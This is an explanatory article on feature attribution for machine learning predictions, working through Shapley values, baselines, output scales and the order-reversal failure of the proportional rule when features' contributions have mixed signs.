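# Feature attribution when contributions have mixed signs, and why proportional allocation then misleads

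## Setting up the game behind a prediction

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input, or feature, a score for its part in that prediction. A lender's model, for example, might predict an applicant's probability of default from income, occupation and number of open accounts. A feature's score is positive if it raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The best-known methods take their arithmetic from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members produce together. They treat the features as players and divide the gap between this prediction and a typical one among them.

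Classical cooperative game theory rarely deals with games in which some players add value and others destroy it. Such games are ordinary in predictive models, where a high income lowers the predicted risk while a string of new accounts raises it. *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, March 2026) describes how mixed signs affect some computationally light ways of dividing the gap. For instance, a rule that divides it in proportion to the features' separate effects can reverse the features' ranking.

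A purely linear model can be explained without a game. If the prediction is β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 and so on, then β_i · x_i is a reasonable score for feature i, according to Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, their paper, adds that this score implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. But when the model multiplies two features together, or passes them through hundreds of decision trees, neither feature has a single coefficient of its own. The game provides a way to split such joint effects.

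### From a model to a game

A cooperative game has a set of players, N, and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. If we know the profit for every possible set of employees, we can ask how much of the profit when everyone works is due to each employee.

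A model does not come with such a record. It accepts only complete rows, so nobody can run it on income alone and see what it returns. Before there is a game, someone has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is absent, and the usual answer is to borrow values for the absent features from other data. Take a background dataset of t rows. To find v(S) for one observation x, go through the background rows one at a time. In each row, overwrite the features in S with their values in x and leave the other features as they are, then run the model on the result. The average of the t outputs is the coalition value:

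v(S) = (1/t) · Σ f(x_S, r_rest), summed over the background rows r,

where x_S stands for the observed values of the features in S and r_rest for the background row's values of all the others. So v(S) is the expected output of the model when only the features in S are known. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, gave the name explanation game to games built from a prediction in this way. Hiraki and colleagues call theirs an XAI-TU game, from "explainable AI" and "transferable utility", the textbook term for games in which a coalition's worth is a single number that its members can share out.

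When every feature is known, v(N) is the prediction f(x), because nothing remains to fill in. The baseline v(∅) is the prediction when no feature is known, which is the model's average output over the background data.

Textbooks on cooperative games usually set v(∅) to zero, since a company with no employees earns nothing. Hiraki and colleagues point out that in an explanation game v(∅) is the baseline, which is generally not zero and has to stay in the formulas. Leaving it out can give a contribution the wrong sign. Suppose the baseline is 10 and three features, each taken alone, have coalition values of 14, 9 and 5. All three values are positive, but only the first feature raises the prediction, while the other two lower it by 1 and 5.

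### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The recipe above draws the absent features from their marginal distribution in the background data, ignoring the values of the known features. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that this breaks the dependencies between features. The recipe can therefore produce inputs that no real case would show, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. The alternative is to draw the absent features from their conditional distribution, using only cases that resemble the observation on the known features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the conditional distribution is harder to estimate, and using it changes what the game measures.

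Merrick and Taly show the change with a toy hiring model for a moving company. The model uses only whether the applicant is male. Its data also record whether the applicant is a good lifter, and every good lifter in the data is male. Nine in ten applicants are men, so the baseline is 0.9. The prediction for a man who lifts well is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.1 for the game to divide. Under the conditional version, knowing that an applicant lifts well implies that he is male, so each feature receives 0.05. Under the marginal version, sex receives the full 0.1 and lifting receives nothing. The conditional result is misleading for anyone auditing the model for discrimination, because it gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses.

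The conditional version can be justified when the question is mainly what can be learned about the outcome from the features, rather than how the model works. Hiraki and colleagues use the marginal version throughout, which they call interventional. It is the natural choice for studying attribution errors because a feature the model does not use cannot gain an effect through correlation, so any credit it receives must come from the rule that divides the gap.

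### A game with three features

Consider the model

f = 4x1 − x2 − 5x3 + 4x1x3.

The observation to explain is (1, 1, 1), and the background dataset is a single row of zeros. Each coalition's value therefore takes one run of the model to compute, with known features set to 1 and unknown features set to 0.

| Features known | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
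| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −5 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | −6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

The baseline is zero here because the model has no constant term and the background row is all zeros. Adding a constant of 10 to the model would raise all eight values by 10 without changing the differences between them.

The amount to divide is the total surplus, D = v(N) − v(∅). In the example D = 2 − 0 = 2.

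A feature's stand-alone contribution is the change in the expected output when that feature alone becomes known: a_i = v(i) − v(∅). The three features have stand-alone contributions of 4, −1 and −5. Their sum, A, is −2, so A and D have opposite signs in this game.

One can also start with every feature known and withhold one of them. The removal contribution is m_i = v(N) − v(N without i). For feature 1 it is 2 − (−6) = 8, and for features 2 and 3 it is 2 − 3 = −1 each. These sum to M = 6. Feature 2 has the same effect alone as it does when the others are already known. Feature 1 has twice the effect when the others are known, while feature 3 lowers the prediction by only 1 in that case, compared with 5 alone.

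The term 4x1x3 is responsible for both discrepancies. It adds nothing until features 1 and 3 are both known, and then it adds 4. Game theorists isolate effects of this kind with Harsanyi dividends, which Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe as the incremental worth of a coalition. The dividend of a set T, written λ_T, is whatever remains of v(T) after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T, where the empty set has the dividend v(∅). For a single feature the dividend is therefore just the stand-alone contribution. For the pair {1, 3} it is

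λ_13 = v(13) − λ_1 − λ_3 − v(∅) = 3 − 4 + 5 − 0 = 4.

The pair {1, 2} has a dividend of 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, and {2, 3} has −6 + 1 + 5 = 0. The dividend of all three features together is 2 − (4 − 1 − 5 + 4) = 0. This game therefore has exactly one nonzero interaction dividend, which is a dividend of a set of two or more features. The dividend λ_T of a set T can also be computed directly, without first finding the dividends of smaller sets, as the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S) over all subsets S of T, where |T| and |S| are the numbers of features in each set.

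### What an attribution should satisfy

An attribution is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. So far these numbers can be anything. Two requirements on them matter most for what follows.

Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to D. Without it, part of D would be missing or counted twice, and the attributions would not account for this prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this condition local accuracy, meaning that the baseline plus all the attributions must equal the model's output.

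A feature is null if adding it to a coalition never changes the coalition's value, so that v(S with i) = v(S) for every S. The null-player property requires such a feature to receive zero. If the example data had a fourth column that f did not use, that column would be null. In economics, violating this property can be tolerable. Hiraki and colleagues observe that when a group has earned far more together than its members could separately, a small share for someone who contributed nothing may be seen as generosity. In an explanation, a non-zero score for a null feature is not acceptable, because it is a false statement about the model.

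Many rules satisfy efficiency, and a fair number satisfy both requirements. They differ in how they treat the interaction dividends.

### The Shapley value

The most common rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, as Hart records in *Shapley Value* (2008). Shapley's paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), opens with the question of what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player. Lundberg and Lee brought the value into wide use in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". SHAP is the Shapley value of an explanation game, which they defined with conditional expectations. They then suggested treating the features as independent to make computation easier, which is one reason both versions of v(S) are in use.

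If the features become known one at a time, in some order, each feature's marginal contribution is the change in the expected output when it becomes known. These contributions add up to D in any order, but how D is split among the features depends on the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all orders, weighted equally.

Three features can be added in six orders. Feature 1 adds 4 in the three orders where it comes before feature 3, and 8 in the three where it comes after and completes the pair, so its average contribution is 6. Feature 3 adds −5 when it comes before feature 1 and −1 when it comes after, so its average is −3. Feature 2 adds −1 in every order. The Shapley values are therefore (6, −1, −3), which sum to 2, as the efficiency property requires.

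Since many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, the standard formula groups them by the set S of features that are already known when feature i arrives:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i.

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. The marginal contributions of feature 1 are 4 when it comes first, 4 after feature 2, 8 after feature 3 and 8 after both, so the formula gives 4/3 + 4/6 + 8/6 + 8/3 = 6.

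The same value has a shorter form in terms of dividends. Every set shares its dividend equally among its members:

φ_i = Σ λ_T / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

In the example, feature 1's attribution is its own dividend of 4 plus half of the pair's 4, or 6. Feature 3's is −5 + 2 = −3, and feature 2's is −1 because it belongs to no pair with a nonzero dividend. Both requirements are easy to check in this form. The dividends of all the non-empty sets sum to D, so splitting each one fully among its members gives efficiency. Every set that contains a null feature has a dividend of zero, so a null feature's attribution is zero.

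| Feature | Stand-alone a_i | Removal m_i | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| Sum | A = −2 | M = 6 | D = 2 |

Defenders of the Shapley value usually argue that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, the null-player property, symmetry (players who always contribute equally receive equal amounts) and linearity (the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions). Il Idrissi and colleagues find this unconvincing as an argument about models. They argue that the axioms constrain only the step from coalition values to attributions, and that no rule for that step can correct a badly chosen v. They also regard efficiency as the only axiom that explanation needs. The hiring example supports their first point, since the 0.05 for lifting was a correct Shapley value of the wrong game. Their second point seems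 too strong, at least for someone who has already chosen a game, because efficiency alone would permit a rule that gives all of D to a null feature.

### How much depends on the background

We used a row of zeros as the background in the example for convenience, and a different row would have produced a different game. If we use (0, 0, 1) instead, the baseline becomes f(0, 0, 1) = −5 and D rises to 7. Feature 3 now has the same value in the observation and in the background, so revealing it changes nothing, and it is a null feature of this game even though the model uses it. The Shapley values are (8, −1, 0). Both sets of values are correct, but the first explains why the output is 2 when an all-zero case gets 0, and the second explains why it is 2 when the case (0, 0, 1) gets −5.

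With several background rows, the attributions average in the same way as the coalition values. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values of the full game are the mean of the Shapley values of the games against each row. A background made up of both rows above would give (7, −1, −1.5), with a D of 4.5. Averaging can hide large attributions when their signs differ between rows. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found a mean attribution of about 3 rentals for the hour of the day, compared with 47 for temperature. But in over 60% of the single-row comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute size. It was positive against some rows and negative against others, and the two nearly cancelled.

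Choosing the background rows is therefore part of defining the question. For a rejected loan application with a score of 0.28, Merrick and Taly compared two backgrounds: all applications, with an average score of 0.14, and only the accepted ones, with an average of 0.05. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio received an attribution of 0.00 against the first background and 0.03 against the second. An applicant who wants to know why others were accepted should get the second comparison. An all-zeros row is no safer as a default, because the meaning of zero depends on how someone coded the data. In a linear model from Chen and colleagues, being male receives an attribution of 0 or −10 against such a row, depending only on which sex the data code as 1.

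### The number of coalition values

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so n features form 2^n coalitions, and computing an exact Shapley value generally requires the value of every one. Three features require eight values, and twenty require 1,048,576. With twenty features and a background of 100 rows, explaining a single prediction takes about 105 million model runs. Practitioners therefore estimate the Shapley value, for example by sampling random orders or, with Kernel SHAP, by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions.

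Some rules take less computation because they skip most coalitions. The proportional rule and the equal-surplus rule use only v(∅), v(N) and the n values v(i), which makes n + 2 values, or 22 for twenty features. A rule that also uses the removal contributions needs the n values with one feature withheld as well, which makes 2n + 2, or 42 for twenty features. With three features, those 2n + 2 values cover all eight coalitions, so such a rule skips coalitions only when there are at least four features.

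## Why contributions differ in sign, and why the totals can disagree

In the three-feature game above, the stand-alone contributions were 4, −1 and −5. They sum to −2, yet the total surplus was +2. Hiraki and colleagues list three ways that signs in explanation games can differ from those in the usual games of economics. The total surplus D can be negative. The stand-alone contributions a_i can differ in sign, which makes the game sign-mixed. Their sum A can also have the opposite sign to D, which is called sign disagreement. Ordinary linear models often produce negative surpluses and sign-mixed games, but sign disagreement occurs only when features interact.

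### Signs in a linear model

Suppose a lender scores risk as

f = 50 − 0.4 · income + 3 · accounts,

with income in thousands and accounts counting those opened in the past year. In the background data the average income is 50 and the average number of new accounts is 2, so the baseline is 36. Revealing one feature of a linear model replaces its average with its actual value and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The stand-alone contribution is therefore

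a_i = β_i · (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i its background mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the same expression for the Shapley value of a linear model under the interventional (marginal) version of the game.

| Income | New accounts | a for income | a for accounts | Prediction | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
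| 60 | 4 | −4 | +6 | 38 | +2 |
| 60 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 29 | −7 |
| 45 | 1 | +2 | −3 | 35 | −1 |

A negative D only means that the prediction is below the baseline. If we use the same dataset as the background and as the rows to explain, the baseline is the mean of those rows' predictions, so D must average to zero over them. Unless the model predicts the same number for every row, some rows have a positive D and others a negative one.

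The same reasoning applies to each feature of a linear model. Differences from a mean average to zero, so any feature that varies and that the model uses raises some predictions and lowers others. A feature with a positive coefficient can therefore have a negative contribution. Here, the coefficient for new accounts is positive, but the feature contributes −3 for an applicant with only one new account.

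With many features, mixed signs are hard to avoid. If each of ten features were equally likely to raise or lower a prediction, independently of the others, all ten contributions would have the same sign in only 2 of 1,024 cases. This is a rough guide, because real features are neither independent nor so evenly balanced, but it suggests that a game with uniform signs will be the exception in most tabular models.

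In all three rows of the table, the two contributions sum exactly to D. This holds for every linear model, so A always equals D in such models, even when the contributions have different signs.

### The gap between D and A

It follows from the definition of dividends in the previous section that v(T) is the sum of the dividends of T and of every subset inside it. For the full set of features this gives

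v(N) = v(∅) + Σ λ_i + Σ λ_T,

where the first sum runs over single features and the second over all sets of two or more. The dividend of a single feature is its stand-alone contribution, so the first sum is A. Moving v(∅) to the left-hand side leaves

D − A = the sum of all interaction dividends.

In the three-feature game the only interaction dividend was the 4 belonging to features 1 and 3, and 2 − (−2) is indeed 4.

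So A and D have opposite signs only when the interaction total has the opposite sign to A and is larger than A in absolute size. With A = −2, an interaction total of +1 would leave D at −1, and the signs would still agree. A negative interaction total of any size would push D further below zero.

D and A differ by the sum of the interaction dividends. Dividends of +4 and −4 cancel and leave D equal to A in a game that is far from additive, so equal totals do not prove that the features act separately. Totals with opposite signs do not prove that interactions dominate the model either. If two features contribute +50 and −49, A is only 1, and an interaction of −2 makes D negative. Sign-mixed games are prone to this because opposing contributions cancel in A, and a modest interaction can then outweigh what is left.

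Unusual observations can be more exposed than typical ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 paper on why accurate models disagree about attributions, describes how a tree model can pick up a joint effect proportional to the product of two features' distances from their means. Write d1 and d2 for those distances, assume that the features are independent, and let the prediction be

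baseline + 3d1 − 4d2 + 0.75 · d1d2.

At d1 = d2 = 1, A is −1 and the interaction is 0.75, so D is −0.25. At d1 = d2 = 2, A doubles to −2 but the interaction quadruples to 3, so D is +1. A linear model fitted to the same data has no product term. Two models that predict about equally well can therefore differ in whether an observation shows sign disagreement.

The result for linear models extends to every additive model, f = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + ..., where each function depends on a single feature and may be curved. In an interventional game, revealing feature i replaces the average of g_i with its value at x_i, whatever else is known, so every interaction dividend is zero. This holds only on the scale on which the model is additive, and it can fail if the game uses conditional expectations.

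### Sign disagreement in a logistic model

Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most widely used classifiers, can show sign disagreement without any product term. The model adds its features' effects on the log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), then converts the total to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In an example with a single background row, the row's log-odds are 2. Changing feature 1 to its observed value adds 3, and changing feature 2 subtracts 2.5.

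| Features known | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

On the log-odds scale, the stand-alone contributions are 3 and −2.5, and their sum A and the surplus D are both 0.5. On the probability scale, the contributions are 0.113 and −0.503, so A is −0.391 (summed before rounding), but the prediction is above the baseline, with D = +0.043. The interaction dividend, D − A, is 0.434, about ten times D.

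The cause is saturation. A probability cannot exceed 1, so near the top of the range even a large change in log-odds has little effect on it. Feature 1 starts from 0.881 and can add at most 0.119, however strong it is. On its own, feature 2 moves the prediction down through the middle of the range, where the curve is steepest, and subtracts 0.5. Once feature 1 is known, though, feature 2 starts from 0.993 and subtracts only 0.069. Feature 1 therefore reduces the effect of feature 2, which doesn't show when each feature acts alone.

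*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a medical example of how strong the compression can be. A triage note contains two redundant warning flags. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds, centred on even odds, would lower the probability by about 0.40 instead of 0.046.

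Whether A and D differ in sign depends on the baseline. With these two effects on the log-odds, they have opposite signs at every baseline probability above about 0.52 and at none below it. At a baseline of 0.119 (log-odds −2), the contributions are 0.612 and −0.108, A is 0.504, and D is 0.063. Both totals are positive, but A is still eight times D.

Lenders are more likely to see the reverse case, because default is usually the rarer outcome. Suppose the baseline probability of default is 0.119, a long repayment history subtracts 3 from the log-odds, and a recent missed payment adds 2.5. Alone, the history lowers the probability to 0.007 and the missed payment raises it to 0.622. Together they lower it to 0.076, yet the separate changes in probability sum to +0.391.

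### How the output scale changes the signs

Since the logistic model is additive in log-odds, one can explain the log-odds instead of the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* does this by running Kernel SHAP on log-odds, and notes that research on perturbing text inputs has almost always used raw probabilities. Other transformations may not help. If we explain the logarithm of the probability in the example, A is −0.727 and D is +0.048, so they still disagree. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), which studies causal effects, defines the absence of an interaction separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds.

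When the background is a single row, D and each a_i are differences between two model outputs. Any rescaling that keeps outputs in the same order therefore preserves the signs of D and each a_i, but it can change the sign of A, the sum of the a_i.

With several background rows, even D can change sign between scales, because the average on one scale does not convert to the average on another. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. A case with log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.818, is therefore below the baseline on the log-odds scale (D = −0.5) and above it on the probability scale (D = +0.077). Both results are correct, but the same case would be explained as a low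 score on the first scale and a high score on the second.

One can also average the probabilities first and then take the log-odds of the result. This defines another game, which is generally not additive even when the model's log-odds are. Moving to log-odds therefore rules out sign disagreement only if the model is additive on that scale and the averaging is also done there. Averaging log-odds is easy with boosted trees, but their log-odds are usually not additive across features. Although the trees' outputs are summed in log-odds, a single tree can split on several features and so create an interaction that a change of scale won't necessarily remove.

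For a model that is additive in log-odds, that scale seems the better choice for describing how the model combines its inputs. The drawback is that few readers think in log-odds. As the example shows, a contribution of −2.5 log-odds may lower the probability by 50 percentage points or by 7.

### How the background data change the signs

In the earlier three-feature model, f = 4x1 − x2 − 5x3 + 4x1x3, the choice of background can create or remove each of the three sign patterns. The observation is still (1, 1, 1) and the prediction is still 2.

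| Background | Baseline | Stand-alone contributions | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4, −1, −5 | −2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −5 | 8, −1, 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | −2.5 | 6, −1, −2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A and D disagree when the baseline is the row of zeros. With (0, 0, 1) as the baseline, feature 3 is null and so has no interactions, and the totals are equal even though the game is still sign-mixed. With (1, 0, 0), the surplus is negative and no contribution is positive. Using the first two rows together as the baseline gives a sign-mixed game whose totals have the same sign but different sizes.

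In a linear model, feature i contributes β_i · (x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average in the background data, so the contribution changes sign when μ_i moves past x_i. For a 70-year-old patient, age raises the predicted risk of death relative to all adults, but lowers it relative to a background of people over 65 whose average age is 75. Neither sign is an error, because each comes from a different comparison. A neutral background would settle which sign to use, but Chen and colleagues warn that one may not exist, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes neutral backgrounds as rare for tabular data.

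Sampling is a less deliberate source of variation. Software often draws a limited number of background rows, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the distribution behind the estimate. If D or A is close to zero, two draws from the same data could give it opposite signs.

### Interventional and conditional expectations

An additive model cannot produce sign disagreement in an interventional game, but it can in a game that uses conditional expectations, because knowing one feature then also changes what we expect of the others. Let f = 2x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The expected value of either feature is then half the known value of the other. The baseline is 0, and the observation x1 = 1, x2 = −1.5 gives a prediction of 0.5.

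| | a_1 | a_2 | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the conditional version, learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected x2 to 0.5, which makes v(1) = 2 + 0.5. Learning that x2 = −1.5 lowers the expected x1 to −0.75, which makes v(2) = −1.5 − 1.5. Each feature's stand-alone contribution includes an estimate of the other feature, and both estimates are wrong for this observation. The interaction dividend of +1 corrects these errors once both values are known, even though the model has no interaction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) similarly attributes departures from additivity in general to interactions in the model for interventional games, and to both interactions and dependence between the features for conditional games.

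Conditional expectations can make a game sign-mixed even when the model uses only one feature. An example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has two correlated binary features, x1 and x2, and a model that returns x1. Suppose the features agree in nine cases out of ten, and take an observation with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The baseline is 0.5. Knowing x1 raises the expected output by 0.5, while knowing only x2 lowers it by 0.4, because x2 = 0 usually means that x1 = 0. In the interventional game, x2 contributes nothing.

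Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the interventional and conditional versions of the game agree only when the features are independent. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, describe a weakness of the interventional version. Many models can fit the same data well while combining the features differently, and interventional attributions can vary greatly between them. For example, if two sensors give almost identical readings, the models f = x1 and f = 5x1 − 4x2 make almost identical predictions. For a reading one unit above average, the interventional contributions are 1 and 0 in the first model and 5 and −4 in the second, while the conditional contributions are close to 1 and 1 in both. The mixed signs come from the second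 model's formula, and retraining might easily remove them.

Chen, Janizek and their co-authors tested whether interventional or conditional attributions are more useful on two tasks. They first fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because setting a feature to its mean in such a model removes exactly β_i · (x_i − μ_i), its interventional attribution. The second task used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. Both results fit the earlier distinction between explaining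 a model and learning about the outcome. In an interventional game, a sign disagreement has to come from the model itself.

### Games in which signs rarely mix

None of this is usual in the games for which economists designed their sharing rules. *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), lecture notes from a Harvard course on economics and computation, defines a cooperative game as one where v(S) is never negative and v(∅) = 0. These two conditions rule out all three sign patterns. Every a_i equals v(i), so none can be negative, and neither can A or D.

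Their example of a shared taxi shows why the restriction is reasonable for people. Three students would pay $10, $15 and $8 for separate rides. The second and third can share a taxi for $17 and save $6. A taxi for all three would cost $40 because of the detour, which is $7 more than riding separately, but the notes set the value of that coalition to zero rather than −7. People can decline to share a taxi at a loss, but a model takes every input, including those that lower its output.

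The same fares also define a cost-sharing game, where v(S) is the cost of serving group S. The two students who share have stand-alone costs of 15 and 8, so A is 23, while D is 17. The interaction dividend is therefore 17 − 23 = −6. It offsets some of the separate costs but cannot outweigh them, because sharing cannot bring a fare below zero. Interactions in an explanation game have no comparable limit, so they can outweigh the separate contributions.

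The notes then apply the Shapley value to a model of census data, using the natural log of the predicted probability as the output f(x). This output is never above zero, so the game does not meet the definition given at the start of the notes. This is not a problem for the Shapley value, because its formula works for values of any sign, but it matters for rules that divide by a sum of contributions and rely on that sum being positive.

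Miroshnikov and colleagues do not count explanation games as cooperative games in the strict sense, because v(∅) is not zero. Subtracting this baseline from every coalition value removes that objection without changing the sign of any contribution.

Some games played on models also have no mixed signs. One can divide the variance of a model's output among the features, rather than a single prediction, with v(S) as the part of the variance that the features in S explain. The empty coalition explains none of the variance, and adding a feature never reduces the part explained, so no contribution is negative. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, mention this game alongside their own, which divides the width of a prediction interval. A width cannot be negative either, but a model trained with an extra feature may produce a wider interval than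 one trained without it, so they warn that a feature's share of the total may fall outside 0 to 1. Non-negative coalition values are therefore not enough to prevent mixed signs when v(∅) is above zero.

### How often the totals disagree

Hiraki and colleagues say that positive and negative values commonly occur together in explanation games, and the argument from linear models supports this. They claim only that A and D can have opposite signs. They ran experiments on housing and credit data but don't report how many predictions showed this disagreement. Such a count would not transfer well to other settings, because even for one model it can change with the background rows and the output scale. Checking a given model takes little computation, though, because it needs the same n + 2 coalition values as the proportional rule, or ten per prediction for the eight features of the housing data.

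## How the proportional rule fails when signs mix

The proportional rule divides the total surplus D in proportion to the features' stand-alone contributions. Feature i receives

a_i · D / A,

where A is the sum of all the stand-alone contributions. If two features contribute 6 and 2 alone and D is 12, then D / A is 1.5 and the attributions are 9 and 3. The rule multiplies every contribution by the same factor, D / A. In a sign-mixed game this factor can be negative, very large, zero or undefined.

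### Why the rule is attractive

The rule takes little compute because it needs only n + 2 coalition values. It is also efficient, meaning that the attributions sum to D, because the stand-alone contributions sum to A and the rule multiplies each by D / A. A null feature has a stand-alone contribution of zero, so it receives zero. If the model is additive, D equals A, the factor is 1, and each feature receives its own stand-alone contribution, which is also its Shapley value.

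However, a feature can get zero from the proportional rule without being null. In the model f = x1 + 5x1x2, with an observation of (1, 1) and a background row of zeros, feature 2 adds nothing alone but adds 5 once feature 1 is known. The rule gives (6, 0), whereas the Shapley values are (3.5, 2.5).

The rule came from cost accounting, where it has a good record. Besner (2017), in *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value*, traces it to a 1975 proposal by Moriarity and cites a 1988 empirical study that found a strong preference for it over the Shapley value. In his example, three districts of a city want a ring road. Ordering their sections separately would cost them 1,300, 1,200 and 1,100 million, or 3,600 million in total, but a joint order costs 3,400 million. The proportional rule multiplies each separate cost by 3,400 / 3,600 and charges the districts about 1,228, 1,133 and 1,039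 million. The Shapley value charges them about 1,233, 1,133 and 1,033 million, a difference of less than 6 million for any district.

Besner then splits the third district into two, with separate costs of 500 and 600 million. Under the Shapley value, each of the other districts pays about 8 million more, although nothing about them has changed. Their bills stay the same under the proportional rule. Banker made this kind of stability one of his axioms when he argued for the rule in 1981. It would also be useful in explanations, since a dataset can often store the same information in one column or several.

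### The games for which theorists defined it

Every number in the ring-road example is a positive cost, and most of the theory has a similar restriction on signs. *Axiomatizations of the proportional division value* (Zou, van den Brink and colleagues, 2019) defines the rule for games in which the stand-alone worths are either all positive or all negative. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) places the same restriction on a related rule, and Besner requires positive stand-alone worths. *The proportional value for positive cooperative games* (Ortmann, 2000) introduces a version for positive games.

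These papers set v(∅) to zero, so a player's stand-alone worth corresponds to a_i in an explanation game once we subtract the baseline. If all the a_i have the same sign, the ratios a_i / A lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so they are ordinary shares and no player can receive more than all of D. With contributions of −3 and 2, the ratios are 3 and −2, which still sum to 1 but assign 300% of D to one feature and −200% to the other.

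Some properties used to justify the rule also stop holding. Zou and colleagues characterise it partly by monotonicity, the requirement that a player's payoff should not fall when the game changes in that player's favour. So if the worth of the full group rises and nothing else changes, nobody should lose. This holds when all the ratios are positive, but a player with a ratio of −2 loses 2 for every unit that D rises.

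The restriction also excludes null features. A null feature has a_i = 0, which is neither positive nor negative, so a single unused column puts an explanation game outside the domain even if all the other contributions are positive. The proportional rule still gives an allocation for that game, as long as A is not zero. But the theorems were proved only for games without null players, even though giving null players zero is one of the two main requirements on an attribution.

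The theorems in these papers give conditions under which the proportional rule is the only one with certain properties. An explanation game with mixed signs violates those conditions, so the theorems remain true but don't apply to it.

### Order reversal

Under the proportional rule, the difference between two features' attributions is

(a_i − a_j) · D / A.

The feature with the larger stand-alone contribution always receives the larger attribution when D / A is positive and the smaller one when D / A is negative. Hiraki and colleagues call the negative case the order-reversal problem. It affects every pair of features with different contributions, so the whole ranking reverses, and every non-zero attribution has the opposite sign to the feature's own effect.

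Their example has two features and a baseline of zero, with v(1) = −3, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 1. Here A is −1 and D is 1. The table compares this example with the three-feature game and with the logistic model from the previous sections, whose baseline probability was 0.881.

| Game | Stand-alone contributions | D / A | Proportional rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | −3, 2 | −1 | 3, −2 | −2, 3 |
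| Three features | 4, −1, −5 | −1 | −4, 1, 5 | 6, −1, −3 |
| Logistic model | 0.113, −0.503 | −0.111 | −0.012, 0.056 | 0.330, −0.286 |

In the three-feature game, feature 2 lowers the prediction by 1 regardless of which other features are known, yet the rule gives it +1. In the logistic model, the rule's scaling factor is small as well as negative, so two strong, opposed effects appear as two weak ones, each with the wrong sign.

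In the lending version of the logistic example, a long repayment history outweighed a recent missed payment, and the predicted probability of default fell from 0.119 to 0.076. The proportional rule attributes −0.056 to the missed payment and +0.012 to the repayment history. An applicant shown these attributions would read that missing a payment had reduced the predicted risk by 5.6 percentage points and that years of repayment had increased it.

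These errors are easy to overlook. The attributions still sum to D, so they pass an efficiency check. Many reports also rank features by the absolute size of their attributions, and this ranking matches that of the stand-alone contributions because the rule multiplies every contribution by the same number. A bar chart sorted this way would list the features in the same order, but every bar would point the wrong way.

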